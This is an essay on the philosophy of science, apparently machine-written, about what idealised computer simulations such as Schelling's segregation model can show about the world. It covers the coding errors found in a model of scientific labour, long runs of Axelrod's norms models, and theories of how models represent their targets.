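# What idealised computer simulations can teach us about the world

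## What an idealised simulation is and why learning from one is puzzling

An idealised computer simulation is a program that works out the consequences of assumptions that its makers know to be false of the target system, which is the part of the world they want to learn about. Economists, sociologists, ecologists and philosophers use such simulations to draw conclusions about markets, cities, animal populations and scientific communities. Philosophers of science ask what, if anything, justifies drawing conclusions about the target from the program's output. Their most common example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of residential segregation.

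### Schelling's checkerboard

One idealised simulation starts with about equal numbers of red and blue counters scattered at random on a board of squares, with at most one counter to a square and some squares left empty so that counters can move. Each counter is an agent, standing for a person or a household, and its neighbours are the counters on the eight squares around it. An agent stays put if at least a third of its neighbours share its colour. Otherwise it moves to the nearest empty square where that condition holds. The run ends when no agent needs to move. In *Micromotives and Macrobehavior* (1978), Schelling has readers play this game with pennies and dimes on an eight-by-eight board, as Sugden recounts in *Credible Worlds* (2000).

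The required third is rounded up to a whole number, so an agent with one to three neighbours needs one of its own colour, an agent with four to six needs two, and an agent with seven or eight needs three. Suppose a blue agent has eight neighbours, two of them blue. It is one short, so it moves to the nearest square that meets its requirement, where it has five neighbours, two of them blue. The move leaves two other agents short. A blue agent near the old square had three blue neighbours out of eight, which was enough, but now has two out of seven and still needs three. A red agent near the new square had two red neighbours out of six, which was also enough, but now has a seventh neighbour, who is blue, and needs three red ones. Both agents will move when their turn comes, and each move may leave other agents short.

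This can start with only a few discontented agents. If all eight surrounding squares are full and a coin toss decides the colour of each, an agent has a 37 in 256 chance, about one in seven, of having two or fewer neighbours of its own colour. Agents with three or more are content with the random mixture.

An online programming textbook contains a run of this kind. Runestone Academy's *Schelling's Model* describes the set-up, in which about 10% of the squares are empty. The agents in the run want 30% of their neighbours to be like them. With at most eight neighbours, this is the same rule as wanting a third, because both fractions round up to the same whole number of neighbours. According to Runestone Academy's *Segregation*, the average share of like neighbours was 50% at the start, 65% after two steps and 76% after ten. According to the notes to the version in NetLogo, a programming environment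 for agent-based models, an agent on a random board has on average as many neighbours of one colour as of the other, so the starting figure is expected. The 76% is surprising because agents who would have accepted being outnumbered two to one ended up, on average, among neighbours three-quarters of whom were like themselves.

Schelling's early results were more qualified than the popular retelling. Schelling (1971), in *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, used a board of 13 rows and 16 columns and moved the counters by hand. In his main example, 138 agents each wanted at least half their neighbours to be like them, and 43 were discontented at the start. The average share of like neighbours rose from 53% to about 83% for one group and from 46% to about 80% for the other. The proportion of agents with no neighbour of the other colour rose from roughly 10% to roughly 40%, or to two-thirds when Schelling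 moved the same agents in a different order. When agents wanted only about a third of their neighbours to be like them, though, he called the resulting segregation "slight", with fewer than 1.5 like neighbours for every unlike one, so under 60% of neighbours were alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) goes further than Schelling did in reporting that mild preferences also produced fully segregated grids.

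Rounding explains part of the gap between "slight" and 76%. Under Schelling's "about one third" rule, agents with five or more neighbours needed two like themselves, whereas in the textbook program an agent with eight neighbours needs three. The rule for moving also matters. *The Varieties of Schelling Model Experience* (Boke, Sorochkin and colleagues, 2025) compared 54 versions of it. When agents looked at neighbourhoods of some three hundred squares and took the nearest suitable spot, segregation set in once they demanded about 45% like neighbours. When they searched the whole board at random, as agents in much recent work do, the threshold was about 35%. With Schelling's small neighbourhood and nearest-square rule, it was about 30%. A demand of one third is therefore close to the level at which segregation appears. The safer version of Schelling's finding is that agents who only refuse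 to be in a local minority end up far more segregated than they asked to be.

### Simulations, agents and idealisations

In its narrow sense, a computer simulation is a program that explores the behaviour of a mathematical model step by step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry ties this sense to equations, typically ones that nobody can solve exactly. The program divides time into small intervals and computes approximate values for each in turn. Schelling's model fits that description badly because the rules for the counters are the whole model, so there is no equation for the program to approximate. It makes more sense to let the narrow definition cover any program that steps through a model, whether the model consists of equations or rules. The philosopher Ramón Alvarado's recent definition also allows both.

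In the broad sense, a simulation is the whole study built around the program: choosing the model, writing the code, displaying and interpreting the output, and justifying the conclusions. The philosopher Eric Winsberg calls this a "simulation study" and warns that its results, unlike those of a simple computation, are not automatically reliable. Running the program, which is a simulation in the narrow sense, is enough to produce the 76% figure, but any claim about an American city depends on the broader study.

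Simulations also differ in whether equations govern the whole system. An equation-based simulation of a storm treats the air as a continuous fluid and updates its state across a grid. A galaxy simulation is made of separate bodies, but it is still equation-based because the equations of gravity govern how they all move. An agent-based model has no such overall equations. It consists of many agents, each following local rules, and the modeller observes the pattern that results in the whole population. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023) explains that the agents may represent people, institutions or microorganisms. The difference affects how much trust a model deserves before anyone has checked its output. The makers of a storm simulation can rely on an established theory of fluids, whereas no established theory implies an agent-based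 rule such as "move if fewer than a third of your neighbours are like you".

Every model leaves things out, and this alone does not make it false. Schelling omitted two processes that he considered real and powerful: organised discrimination, legal or illegal, and the sorting of people by income. He wrote that, on grounds of civil rights and social equity, his own topic of individual choice might rank third behind them. An idealisation, by contrast, is an assumption that a model's makers know to be false of the target system. Schelling's model assumes that everyone of the same colour has identical preferences, that everyone belongs to one of two groups, and that all homes are uniform squares, none of which is true of any city.

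The distinction between leaving something out and assuming something false blurs once the simulation runs. On a board without prices, a counter can move to any vacant square that suits it. This amounts to assuming that no family ever finds a street too expensive and no landlord ever turns one away.

A toy model is a very simple and strongly idealised model, and Schelling's is a standard example. The strategy of building toy models is known as KISS, for "Keep it Simple, Stupid". The modeller starts with the simplest possible model and complicates it only when forced to. In *From KISS to KIDS*, Edmonds and Moss (2005) proposed the reverse, KIDS, for "Keep it Descriptive Stupid". A KIDS modeller starts with the widest available range of evidence, including anecdotes and expert opinion, and simplifies only when the model and the evidence justify it. Edmonds and Moss gave the example of a simulation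 of household water demand in which people influence one another.

The argument for KISS is that a person can understand why a simple model behaves as it does. The blue agent's move above takes a paragraph to explain. Explaining a move in a model with incomes, mortgages and school districts might take a week, and the modeller might still not know which ingredient caused it. The argument for KIDS is that understanding a model is of limited use if the model doesn't resemble anything real. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most agent-based models in the philosophy of science follow KISS, so the doubts about KISS apply to them too.

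Scientists first used computer simulation in meteorology and nuclear physics, just after the Second World War. Hegselmann (2017), in *Thomas C. Schelling and James M. Sakoda*, traces the checkerboard model to the 1949 dissertation of the social psychologist James Sakoda, who published a mature version in 1971, in the first issue of the *Journal of Mathematical Sociology*. Schelling had set out his own model in a memorandum for the RAND Corporation, *Models of Segregation* (1969), and his article appeared in the journal's second issue. Sakoda's model was more general than Schelling's but was cited only twice in its first ten years. Another founding case is the work on the evolution of cooperation that the political scientist Robert Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton published in 1981. Ecologists developed similar methods under the name "individual-based modelling", and from about 2007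 philosophers of science built agent-based models of scientific communities.

### The puzzle

Schelling's model represents a city as a checkerboard and its residents as counters that move depending on their eight neighbours. Real cities are not checkerboards, and real people also consider things like rent when they choose a home. Many readers of Schelling are still convinced that they learned something about cities, but it is hard to say what they learned or how, since they only watched counters move and did not observe a city.

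Sugden, a theoretical economist who admires Schelling's model, admits to a trace of doubt about whether models of this kind help anyone understand the world or whether their builders are only playing a game. The same puzzle appears in the notebook entry *The Schelling Model* (2012), which describes the model as extremely beautiful and a source of profound insight into how individual actions can add up to an outcome that nobody wants. The next sentence says the model has "absolutely nothing to do with" the way racial segregation arose in America.

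Schelling was selective about which of his model's results he applied to the real world. He thought his exact figures were unlikely to have any counterpart in real life, but that comparisons between runs, such as the effect of making a minority smaller, might extend to it. In one run, he unexpectedly found that the more demanding colour ended up packed closely together, with 17% of its territory vacant, while the less demanding colour spread out over territory that was 37% vacant. He declined to read this as a finding about housing density because the model contained no incomes, family sizes or cost of space. But the model also lacked these when it produced the segregation. He treated the two results differently because of what he already knew about cities, not because of anything in the program.

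Much of the disagreement about such models comes from running together four things that a person might learn from one.

One thing we can learn from a simulation is what follows from its rules. Given this board, this demand and this way of moving, the average share of like neighbours rises to about three-quarters. This claim is only about the model, so a bug in the code could undermine it but census data could not. Even the person who wrote the rules may not know such results in advance. Schelling found, for instance, that when one group is much smaller than the other, the minority's clusters grow larger as the minority shrinks.

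A stronger claim, about what is possible, is that sharp segregation can arise among people none of whom wants it. Schelling stated his conclusion at about this strength in 1978, in a passage that Sugden quotes: "We can at least persuade ourselves that certain mechanisms could work". This claim is enough to undermine the argument that a segregated city must be full of bigots. How much more it shows depends on what "could" means, because something may be possible for counters on a board but impossible, or very improbable, for families with leases and jobs.

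A forecast, such as "If the residents of this city become more tolerant, its neighbourhoods will mix", needs measured preferences, a real map and some record of success. The tabletop version has none of these, though researchers have since compared versions of the model with data from real cities. Not every modeller wants to forecast. Sakoda wrote that a model "is not necessarily used to predict behavior in a situation", and he valued his own for making concepts precise and giving insight into basic principles.

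Finally, reproducing a pattern on the board does not establish what causes it in the world. "American cities are segregated because their residents have mild preferences for neighbours like themselves" is a claim about actual causes, and other motives can produce the same pattern. In one of Schelling's variants, the agents wanted three like neighbours on the eight surrounding squares and did not care whether the other squares were empty or held the opposite colour. They ended up with just over 75% like neighbours, and 38% of them had no neighbour of the other colour, which is close to what he got from agents who demanded at least half. Hegselmann observes that in Sakoda's model, too, two quite different sets of attitudes, which Sakoda named "segregation" and "mutual suspicion", lead to about the same final arrangement by different routes. Organised discrimination, which Schelling left out,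 can also separate two groups. The two sentences in the notebook entry are therefore consistent, because individual choices could bring about a segregation that nobody wants even if that is not how it came about in America.

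## What running the program establishes

Researchers have published wrong claims about what follows from a simulation's rules, though such claims may seem safe because the computer follows the rules and the modeller reads off the result. Philosophers also disagree about what sort of evidence a run provides, even when everything works.

### A run as an argument

Beisbart (2012), in *How can computer simulations produce new knowledge?*, answers that to run a simulation is to carry out an argument. The starting state and the rules are the premises, and the later states are the conclusion. His example is a piece of gum that hangs from a ceiling by a thread while someone pushes it back and forth and friction slows it down. Two premises give its angle and its angular velocity at the start. Two more give the step from one moment to the next:

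new angle = old angle + interval × old velocity

new velocity = old velocity + interval × acceleration

Gravity, friction and the push together determine the acceleration at the start of each interval. If the angle is 0.20 radians, the velocity 0.50 radians per second and the interval a hundredth of a second, the new angle is 0.205 radians. The program repeats the sums for angle and velocity as many times as the modeller likes. The conclusion is the list of all later angles and velocities, and anyone who accepts the premises has to accept it.

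In Schelling's model, the premises are the starting position of every counter, the order of moves, the share of like neighbours each agent demands and the rule for moving. The conclusion is the final board. Beisbart would state the result as a conditional, that if these premises hold, this conclusion follows. Someone can assert this conditional without believing that the premises or the conclusion are true of anything, so the view also covers idealised simulations. Their premises are false, but would support the conclusion if they were true.

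A conclusion can be new even when the premises already contain it, because people do not automatically know everything that follows from what they know. Anyone who knows the rules of arithmetic can work out 7,919 × 6,841, but hardly anyone knows that the answer is 54,173,879. Beisbart, discussing how thought experiments can produce new knowledge, says that a conclusion is new at least in the sense that nobody believed it before. He leaves it to anyone who wants a stronger sense of "new" to define it. On his view the computer is dispensable in principle, because a person could go through the same argument by hand, as Schelling did with his counters. In practice most of these arguments are far too long to work through that way.

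The argument view needs some adjustment to fit real programs. Computers round numbers off, so a machine that adds a ten-billionth to ten billion may return exactly ten billion. Beisbart therefore weakens the conclusion to the claim that the quantities take approximately the values in the output. He also restricts his reconstruction to programs whose output depends only on their input, whereas most agent-based models use random numbers. Those numbers usually come from a fixed formula that starts from a number called a seed. If the seed counts as a premise, a single run is still a deduction, but its conclusion holds only for that seed, as with the programming textbook's figure of 76% similar neighbours. The claim that boards like this usually end up at about three-quarters generalises from a sample of runs, so it can be wrong even if every run in the sample was correct.

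Even a valid argument is not enough for knowledge, because a user might receive the right output from a program they had no reason to trust. Beisbart (2017) accepts that the user also needs reasons to believe that the computer carried out the right inference.

### A run as an experiment

Other philosophers, including Norton and Suppe (2001), hold that simulations provide knowledge because they are experiments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's description of their account, certain formal relations connect a model, the physical system and the computer in a valid simulation, so the computer can serve as an instrument for detecting real phenomena. The encyclopedia objects that hardly any real simulation meets such strict conditions. An idealised simulation like Schelling's is even less likely to meet them.

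Wendy Parker's version is easier to defend. A running computer is a physical system, and a modeller who changes its settings and watches the result is experimenting on it. To learn about another system as well, the modeller needs the two to be alike in the relevant respects. Gilbert and Troitzsch had objected that a chemist controls the actual chemicals under study, whereas a simulator controls only a model. But many experimenters work on stand-ins too. Frigg and Reiss, in *The Philosophy of Simulation*, mention researchers who use mice to find out whether smoking causes cancer in humans, and engineers who test a scale model of a wing in a wind tunnel. These experimenters also need an argument that what they find in the stand-in holds for the thing they care about.

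Mary Morgan, a historian and philosopher of economics, argues that a model can surprise the person who runs it, but an experiment can also confound them by producing something their theory cannot explain. Schelling did not expect the more demanding colour to end up packed tightly together on his checkerboard, but this followed from his rules, and he could go back to them to find out why. A real family might move for a reason nobody had thought of, and no run of the checkerboard could reveal that reason.

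Emily Parke objects that modellers are often surprised, because they cannot foresee all the consequences of their code and often did not write all of it. She thinks that what researchers happen to know is a poor basis for separating simulations from experiments. Adrian Currie defends Morgan by defining surprise without reference to anyone's state of mind. On his account, experiments, unlike simulations, bring theory into contact with the world. Currie seems right at this first step, since everything in a simulation's output comes from the rules, the inputs and the machine.

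The experiment view corrects the argument view on the role of the machine. A run shows what the rules imply only if a physical device executed them properly, and no one can tell by logic alone whether it did. Modellers also have to handle their output much as experimenters handle data. Winsberg (2003) points out in *Simulated Experiments* that a formula solving an equation describes a whole class of systems at once, while a numerical method leaves the modeller with "a big pile of numbers". To find a general pattern in these numbers, modellers have to run many trials with different settings and then use statistics and graphs.

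### Checking the program

Verification means checking that the program computes what its designers intended, and engineers divide it into two tasks. Code verification checks that the code carries out the intended procedure. When that procedure approximates equations nobody can solve exactly, solution verification checks that its results are close enough to the true solution.

Solution verification is easiest to see when the true solution is known. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and always grows at a rate equal to its current size. After one unit of time it should be about 2.718. A program that covers that time in ten equal steps, using the same method as for the hanging gum, gets 2.594. With twenty steps it gets 2.653, and with forty 2.685. The error roughly halves with each doubling of the steps, from 0.125 to 0.065 to 0.033, as it should with this method. Modellers usually do not know the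 true answer, so they check whether the results settle down as the steps get smaller. Here the first doubling changes the result by 0.060 and the second by only 0.032.

The checkerboard has no underlying equation, so nearly everything depends on verifying the code. Testing is the obvious way to do this, but testing every route through a program soon becomes impossible as the number of branches grows. Each branch, where the program does one of two things depending on some condition, doubles the number of routes if the conditions are independent. A program with 27 branches has 2²⁷ routes, or 134,217,728. Testing one per second would take more than four years. A machine that tested a million per second would finish in just over two minutes, but with 60 branches it would need about 36,500 years.

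John Symons and Jack Horner estimate that a typical scientific program has more than a hundred million paths. In other fields, people deal with such numbers by sampling. A factory inspector who tests a few hundred light bulbs can estimate how many of the rest are faulty, given some assumptions about how faults are distributed. Symons and Horner argue that those assumptions are not justified for software, because its branching allows an error to affect some paths but not others. They conclude that the only effective way to describe how errors are distributed in a program is to test every path, which nobody can do.

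Testing therefore cannot guarantee that a program is correct, but checking the code is still useful. Someone who spots an error while reading a line of code learns something about every execution path that includes that line. Toy models are often short enough to read in full.

### A coding error in a model of science

In *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg and Muldoon (2009) modelled how scientists divide up the work on a research topic. Each square on a 101-by-101 grid stands for one approach to the topic, meaning a combination of questions, instruments, methods and background theories. The height of a square is the significance of what that approach would reveal. Two hills rise from a plain of zero significance, and the scientists start at random places on the plain. "Controls" ignore everyone else and try to climb. "Followers" prefer squares that others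 have already visited, and "mavericks" avoid such squares. Weisberg and Muldoon reported that mavericks vastly outperformed the other two types and stimulated followers to achieve more, and that a mixture of mavericks and followers would therefore be ideal in many fields.

Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, noticed that the controls had done strangely badly. Groups of ten controls had taken 6,075 steps on average to find both peaks, when they found them at all. Alexander and colleagues tried agents that wandered over the plain at random and went uphill once they reached a slope, and these needed 249 steps. The wanderers had some advantage on the hills because they could detect which way was up, but that could hardly explain a 24-fold difference. The team then inspected the original code, which Weisberg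 and Muldoon had made available.

Under the published rule, a control begins every cycle by moving forward one square. On the plain it should therefore walk in a straight line, with a 2% chance per cycle of changing direction. The program left out that first move, so controls on the plain stood still 98% of the time. The comparison was therefore between agents who moved every cycle and agents who hardly moved.

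The mistake in the followers' code was a single comparison sign. A follower was supposed to move to a visited neighbouring square only if that square was more significant than its own, but the program tested for "greater than or equal to". Every square on the plain has zero significance. A follower with nobody nearby would therefore step onto a random square and then step back, because the square it had just left was now a visited neighbour of equal significance. It went back and forth between the two squares for the rest of the run. In the original results, none of the groups of ten followers found both peaks, and only 3% found even one.

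Alexander and colleagues corrected both rules and ran the model again:

| Type of scientist | Groups of 10 that found both peaks | Significant area explored by 10 after 500 steps | Significant area explored by 200 after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 100% | 27% | 89% |
| Followers | 79% | 7% | 29% |
| Mavericks | 75% | 9% | 51% |

Mavericks still explored more than followers, but the controls, who ignore everyone else, explored more than both. Adding mavericks also no longer helped the followers. A hundred followers on their own explored 23% of the significant area in 1,000 steps. When 50 mavericks joined them, the followers themselves explored 21%, so the whole gain came from the mavericks' own exploration. Weisberg and Muldoon had written that mavericks help followers to get unstuck, but in their program the followers were stuck mainly because of the wrong sign.

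This correction took six years to appear. Šešelja (2022), in *What Kind of Explanations Do We Get from Agent-Based Models*, describes a first wave of simple models of science, whose builders cared more about exploratory insights than about validity, and a second wave of studies that tested those models. The correction leaves open whether scientists should divide their labour in this way. Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, blames implausible modelling choices for the finding that it would be best if everyone explored new approaches. In her alternative model, a mixture of explorers and followers helps, with one restriction.

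### Five short runs of a model of norms

A program can be free of bugs and still mislead its author about what the model does. Axelrod published two models of social norms in 1986, and Galan and Izquierdo reprogrammed both from scratch in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* (2005). In both models, twenty agents repeatedly get the chance to cheat. An agent that cheats gains 3 points, and every other agent loses 1. An agent's "boldness" is the highest risk of being seen at which it will still cheat. Its "vengefulness" is the probability that it punishes a cheat it sees. Punishing takes 9 points from the cheat and 2 from the punisher. The second model adds what Axelrod called a metanorm, which lets agents also punish anyone who saw a cheat and did nothing, with the same losses on each side. After every four rounds, the agents with the highest scores leave extra copies of themselves, those with the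 lowest leave none, and small random mutations alter some copies.

Axelrod ran each model five times for 100 generations. Without metanorms, the five runs had three quite different outcomes, though he rightly concluded that the norm against cheating would usually collapse. With metanorms, the norm held in all five runs, and he concluded that metanorms can prevent cheating "if the initial conditions are favourable enough". Galan and Izquierdo ran the metanorms model 1,000 times, for up to a million generations. After 100 generations the norm was in place in almost every run, as Axelrod had found, but it later collapsed in most of them.

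The collapse happens because, once hardly anyone cheats, a vengeful agent and a forgiving one score the same, so the average level of vengefulness can drift downwards by chance. When somebody cheats again, few agents punish it, and bold agents start to do well. Galan and Izquierdo also showed mathematically that the starting conditions make no difference in the long run. Each agent has one of 64 possible strategies, so the population has 64²⁰ possible states, roughly a 1 followed by 36 zeros. Mutation can take the population from any state to any other in a single generation, so the share of time it eventually spends in each state does not depend on where it began. The web page *Axelrod's metanorms models* notes that this would not hold without mutation, because the population could then get stuck in one state permanently.

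Small changes to the numbers also reversed the outcome. Galan and Izquierdo thought mild metanorm penalties were more realistic, since people who complain to a latecomer seldom complain to colleagues who said nothing. When they divided these penalties and the payoff agents lose by imposing them by ten, the norm collapsed quickly. When they instead raised the reward for cheating from 3 to 10, the norm held in almost every run. The larger reward keeps some agents cheating, so those who fail to punish cheating are more likely to be caught.

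Axelrod's five short runs were correct, but they could not support his conclusion that metanorms can sustain a norm, even as a claim about his own model. Galan and Izquierdo stress that nobody in 1986 had the computing power for the runs they did. One could object that the millionth generation doesn't matter, since real societies change too much for any fixed set of rules to apply for so long. Galan and Izquierdo seem right to reply that the model does not specify how much real time a generation represents, and that saying metanorms can sustain a norm, rather than only delay its collapse, is a claim about the long run.

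Axelrod's published description also did not specify exactly how his program kept the population at twenty, so Galan and Izquierdo had to choose a method. They report that a different choice in the special case where all agents have the same score can significantly change the long-run results.

### Trusting a process that nobody can follow

Each generation in Axelrod's model contains 80 opportunities to cheat, so a thousand runs of a million generations contain 80 billion. A person who inspected one per second would need more than 2,500 years. Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to someone at a given time if they do not know, at that time, every element of it that matters to whether its result is right. Such opacity is common and can often be removed. The followers' code was opaque to readers of the 2009 article, but it was no longer opaque in that respect to anyone who found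 the wrong sign. Humphreys uses a stronger term, essentially opaque, for a process whose relevant elements a person cannot all know because of their nature, and he holds that computer simulations are essentially opaque to human beings.

Whether he is right about toy models depends on which elements matter. No human will ever know all the relevant elements if they include each of the 80 billion opportunities, but a careful reader can know most of them if the rules, the code and some facts about the machine are enough. Neither of the two failures above involved essential opacity, since people found the causes and explained them in a few paragraphs. It is already hard to justify trusting the output of such a process, and understanding the world through it may require more than trust.

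Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argue that people can trust a simulation's results without looking inside the process that produced them. Their view, computational reliabilism, adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's idea that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly yields true beliefs, even if the believer cannot say why the process works. Most people trust their eyesight on this basis. For simulations, the outside signs of reliability include established methods of checking, the competence of the experts involved and the practices of the research community. Durán and Formanek add that these signs must themselves be shown to be reliable.

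John Symons and Ramón Alvarado argue that trust in people and their methods does not automatically extend to the things they build. They were responding to a related claim by some philosophers that users may rely on a simulation by default, as they rely on testimony, because experts built it on sound mathematics. They reply that nobody trusts a person to do sums correctly just because the rules of arithmetic are sound. The person needs a track record, and so does a program. Complex simulations often have no track record, because they are new or combine old parts in new ways.

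According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is unclear whether computational reliabilism escapes this objection, because Durán and Formanek do not say where their chain of reliable sources ends. Symons and Horner's argument creates another difficulty, because if nobody can estimate how errors are distributed in a program, it is hard to know that the program is right most of the time. Alvarado adds that users need to know how an instrument fails as well as how often.

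The model of scientific labour is a problem for both sides. It had the outside signs of a reliable program, since two competent philosophers wrote it and a leading journal published it, but its code was wrong. Yet the first clue to the error came from outside the code, when agents who wandered at random did better than agents who were trying to climb. Outside checks can reveal that something is wrong with a program, but in this case finding the error required reading the code.

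### Does simulation raise new philosophical problems?

Winsberg has argued that simulation needs its own epistemology, an account of what justifies believing its results. His main examples come from physics, where modellers start from an accepted theory, add approximations and tricks that the theory does not supply, and apply the resulting model where data are scarce. Frigg and Reiss reply that scientists have always built models in much the same way with pencil and paper. They think two familiar questions remain. The first, whether the computer's answer is close enough to the true solution of the equations, is mathematical. The second, whether the model represents its target system correctly, is a matter of validation and arises for every model.

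Winsberg argues that modellers cannot separate the model from the method of calculation. *Simulated Experiments* discusses simulations of a shock wave hitting a bubble of gas. Important effects occur at scales smaller than any grid a computer can handle, so modellers have to include assumptions that contradict their theory. One of these, artificial viscosity, treats the fluid as much thicker than it is. It is hard to say whether this assumption belongs to the model of the fluid or to the method of calculation. Modellers sometimes even choose their equations to cancel errors that the step-by-step method introduces. They then compare the results of the two together with known facts about the target, and a good match does not show that either the model or the method is right on its own.

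Frigg and Reiss accept this as a description of what modellers do, but insist that there are still two questions, both worth asking. If a simulation fails to match the data, its makers need to know whether to fix the equations or the calculation. If it succeeds, two errors may have cancelled out, and they may not cancel where there are no data to check against. If scientists can solve a model exactly and it fails, they know that its assumptions are at fault, but when a simulation fails, the fault may lie in the assumptions, the calculation or both. Philosophers call this the Duhem problem, after the physicist Pierre Duhem, who pointed out that experiments test groups of hypotheses together. Frigg and Reiss concede that its appearance inside modelling is new.

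For simple agent-based models, Frigg and Reiss have the stronger argument. Alexander and colleagues found the errors in the code without any data about real scientists, so in that case the program could be checked separately from the model. A different problem is that these models have no equations to compare the program with, so the only standard is what the modeller meant, as far as the published description records it. If that description has a gap, as Axelrod's did, two programs can fit it and give different results, and nobody can say which of them is the model.

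## How a claim about the model becomes a claim about the world

A correct run of Schelling's program shows that counters with mild demands end up in clusters. The counters are not people, so a claim about where people live needs a further step. Studying one thing in order to draw conclusions about another is usually called surrogative reasoning, a term from Swoyer's *Structural representation and surrogative reasoning* (1991). Passengers do this when they plan a journey on a map of the London Underground. They see that a coloured line joins two circles on the map, and translate this into the claim that trains run directly between two stations.

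The Underground map has a printed key, and its makers could check it against the railway. Schelling's board had no key, and philosophers disagree about how results on a board like his translate into claims about the world. Chakravartty (2010), in *Informational versus functional theories of scientific representation*, sorts their accounts into two families. "Informational" accounts are based on an objective relation between the model and its target, such as similarity, while "functional" accounts are based on what people do with the model.

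### Shared structure

Swoyer's own, informational answer is that a representation and the thing it depicts share a structure, so conclusions about one carry over to the other. A structure here is a collection of objects and a list of which objects stand in which relations. In a row of three counters, for example, "next to" holds between the first and second and between the second and third. Three houses in a terrace have the same structure if "next door to" holds between the matching pairs. Anyone who sees that only the middle counter has two neighbours can conclude the same about the middle house.

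If the matching is one-to-one and preserves every relation in both directions, it is an isomorphism. Swoyer proposed a less demanding kind of mapping, and other philosophers have proposed several more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016), by Roman Frigg and James Nguyen, who defend a rival account, raises objections to all of them. Many different systems share the same structure. A pendulum has the same mathematical structure as a certain kind of electric circuit, so structure alone cannot settle which of the two a model is about. A city also has no single structure. The pattern of relations among its residents depends on whether "neighbour" means someone who lives next door or someone whose children attend the same school. Somebody has to choose the relation before comparing the city with the board.

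Most of these problems go away if a user proposes that the board and the city share a structure, because the proposal can be true or false and can pick out one city and one relation. But then the user's proposal makes the board a model of that city, and shared structure determines only whether the model is accurate.

### What the user adds

The philosopher R. I. G. Hughes divided the use of a model into three steps. In denotation, the user lets the board stand for a city and the counters for its households. In demonstration, the user works out a result within the model, here by running the program. In interpretation, the user turns that result into a claim about the city. The coding errors in Weisberg and Muldoon's model of science were failures of demonstration, but a correctly coded program can still lead to a false claim at the interpretation step. Hughes did not offer the three steps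 as a definition of representation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticises him for saying little about how interpretation works.

In *An Inferential Conception of Scientific Representation*, Suárez deliberately asks for less, setting two necessary conditions. People must use the model in a way that leads an informed user to think of the target, and the model must allow competent users to draw specific inferences about the target. In his example, two pens stand for ships and a sheet of paper for the sea. The pens can cross paths and collide, so a user can infer that the ships may too. If the pens stood for the sea and the paper for the ships, the user could infer much less. Schelling's board works in the same way. Its counters stand for households and its squares for homes, and swapping them would represent homes as moving between households.

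Suárez does not think a single deeper feature makes such inferences possible in every case. It may sometimes be similarity and sometimes isomorphism. Contessa, in *Representation, Interpretation, and Surrogative Reasoning*, objects that this leaves the use of models as mysterious as soothsaying. On his account, users can draw inferences because they have adopted an interpretation of the model in terms of the target. They take the model as a whole to denote the target. They also pair the relevant objects in the model one-to-one with those in the target, leaving none unpaired, and do the same for properties and relations. These pairings work as rules of inference. If the circle marked "Holborn" denotes Holborn station and a coloured line denotes a direct train service, then a line from Holborn to Bethnal Green allows the user to infer that direct trains run between them.

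Contessa calls an inference valid if it follows these rules, and sound if its conclusion is also true. On a map from the 1930s, no line joins Euston to Oxford Circus. The inference that no direct train runs between them is valid but no longer sound, because the Victoria line now connects them. Similarly, it is valid to infer from Schelling's board that all residents of a city have identical preferences, but a competent user knows not to believe it. Users need background knowledge, as well as the rules, to decide which valid inferences to trust.

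One-to-one pairing suits a railway map better than a toy model. In *Getting Serious About Similarity*, Weisberg (2012) compares Schelling's model with Philadelphia. The run he shows has 2,000 agents of two kinds, while Philadelphia has about one and a half million residents, of whom about 44% were African American, 39% white, 12.5% Latino and 5.4% Asian in the 2010 census. No agent in the model stands for a particular Philadelphia household. Contessa allows that other kinds of interpretation are conceivable, but he works out only the one-to-one kind in detail.

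### A key for the checkerboard

Frigg and Nguyen's own account uses a key to translate properties instead of pairing individual objects. They call it DEKI, for denotation, exemplification, keying-up and imputation.

An interpretation first has to turn an ordinary object into a model. The Phillips-Newlyn machine, for example, is a set of pipes and tanks that represents an economy, with a rule for how much money a litre of water stands for. In Schelling's tabletop version, a penny stands for a household of one group and a dime for a household of the other. A square is a home, touching squares are nearby homes, and sliding a coin to an empty square is moving house. These rules don't refer to any real city. Denotation happens when somebody adds that the board stands for one, such as Philadelphia.

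A model exemplifies a property if it has the property and also draws attention to it. A paint manufacturer's sample card is both blue and rectangular, but it exemplifies only the blue. Schelling's final board exemplifies clustering, and in particular the fact that the coins are much more clustered than their demands require. It does not exemplify its other properties, such as having edges, 64 squares and a cash value. The board literally contains clusters of coins, but it has segregated neighbourhoods only under the interpretation. Pictures raise the same issue. Frigg and Nguyen point out in *Notes to Scientific Representation* that a picture cannot literally have speed or elegance, so Nelson Goodman and Catherine Elgin, whose theory DEKI extends, say that it exemplifies them metaphorically.

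The key then converts the exemplified property into one that the user is prepared to ascribe to the target. The two properties can be identical, but for an idealised model they usually differ. Take the programming textbook's run, in which agents who wanted 30% like neighbours ended up with 76%. Four different keys give four different claims about Philadelphia:

| What the key does | Resulting claim about Philadelphia | What would count against the claim |
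|---|---|---|
| Keeps the figure | On average, 76% of a resident's neighbours belong to the resident's own group | A different figure from the census |
| Keeps the pattern but drops the figure | Residents have more neighbours like themselves than they demand | A survey in which they demand as many as they have |
| Turns the pattern into a tendency | Mild preferences would push the city towards segregation, though other forces might cancel the push | Evidence that such preferences have no such effect even when nothing interferes |
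| Turns the pattern into a possibility | Mild preferences could segregate the city | An argument that no realistic process leads from such preferences to segregation |

Imputation is the step in which the user makes the claim, by ascribing a property to Philadelphia. The representation is accurate if Philadelphia has that property.

DEKI clearly describes Schelling's practice. His key omitted the exact figures and had no entry for housing density. It is harder to say why these choices were right.

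### Scoring similarity

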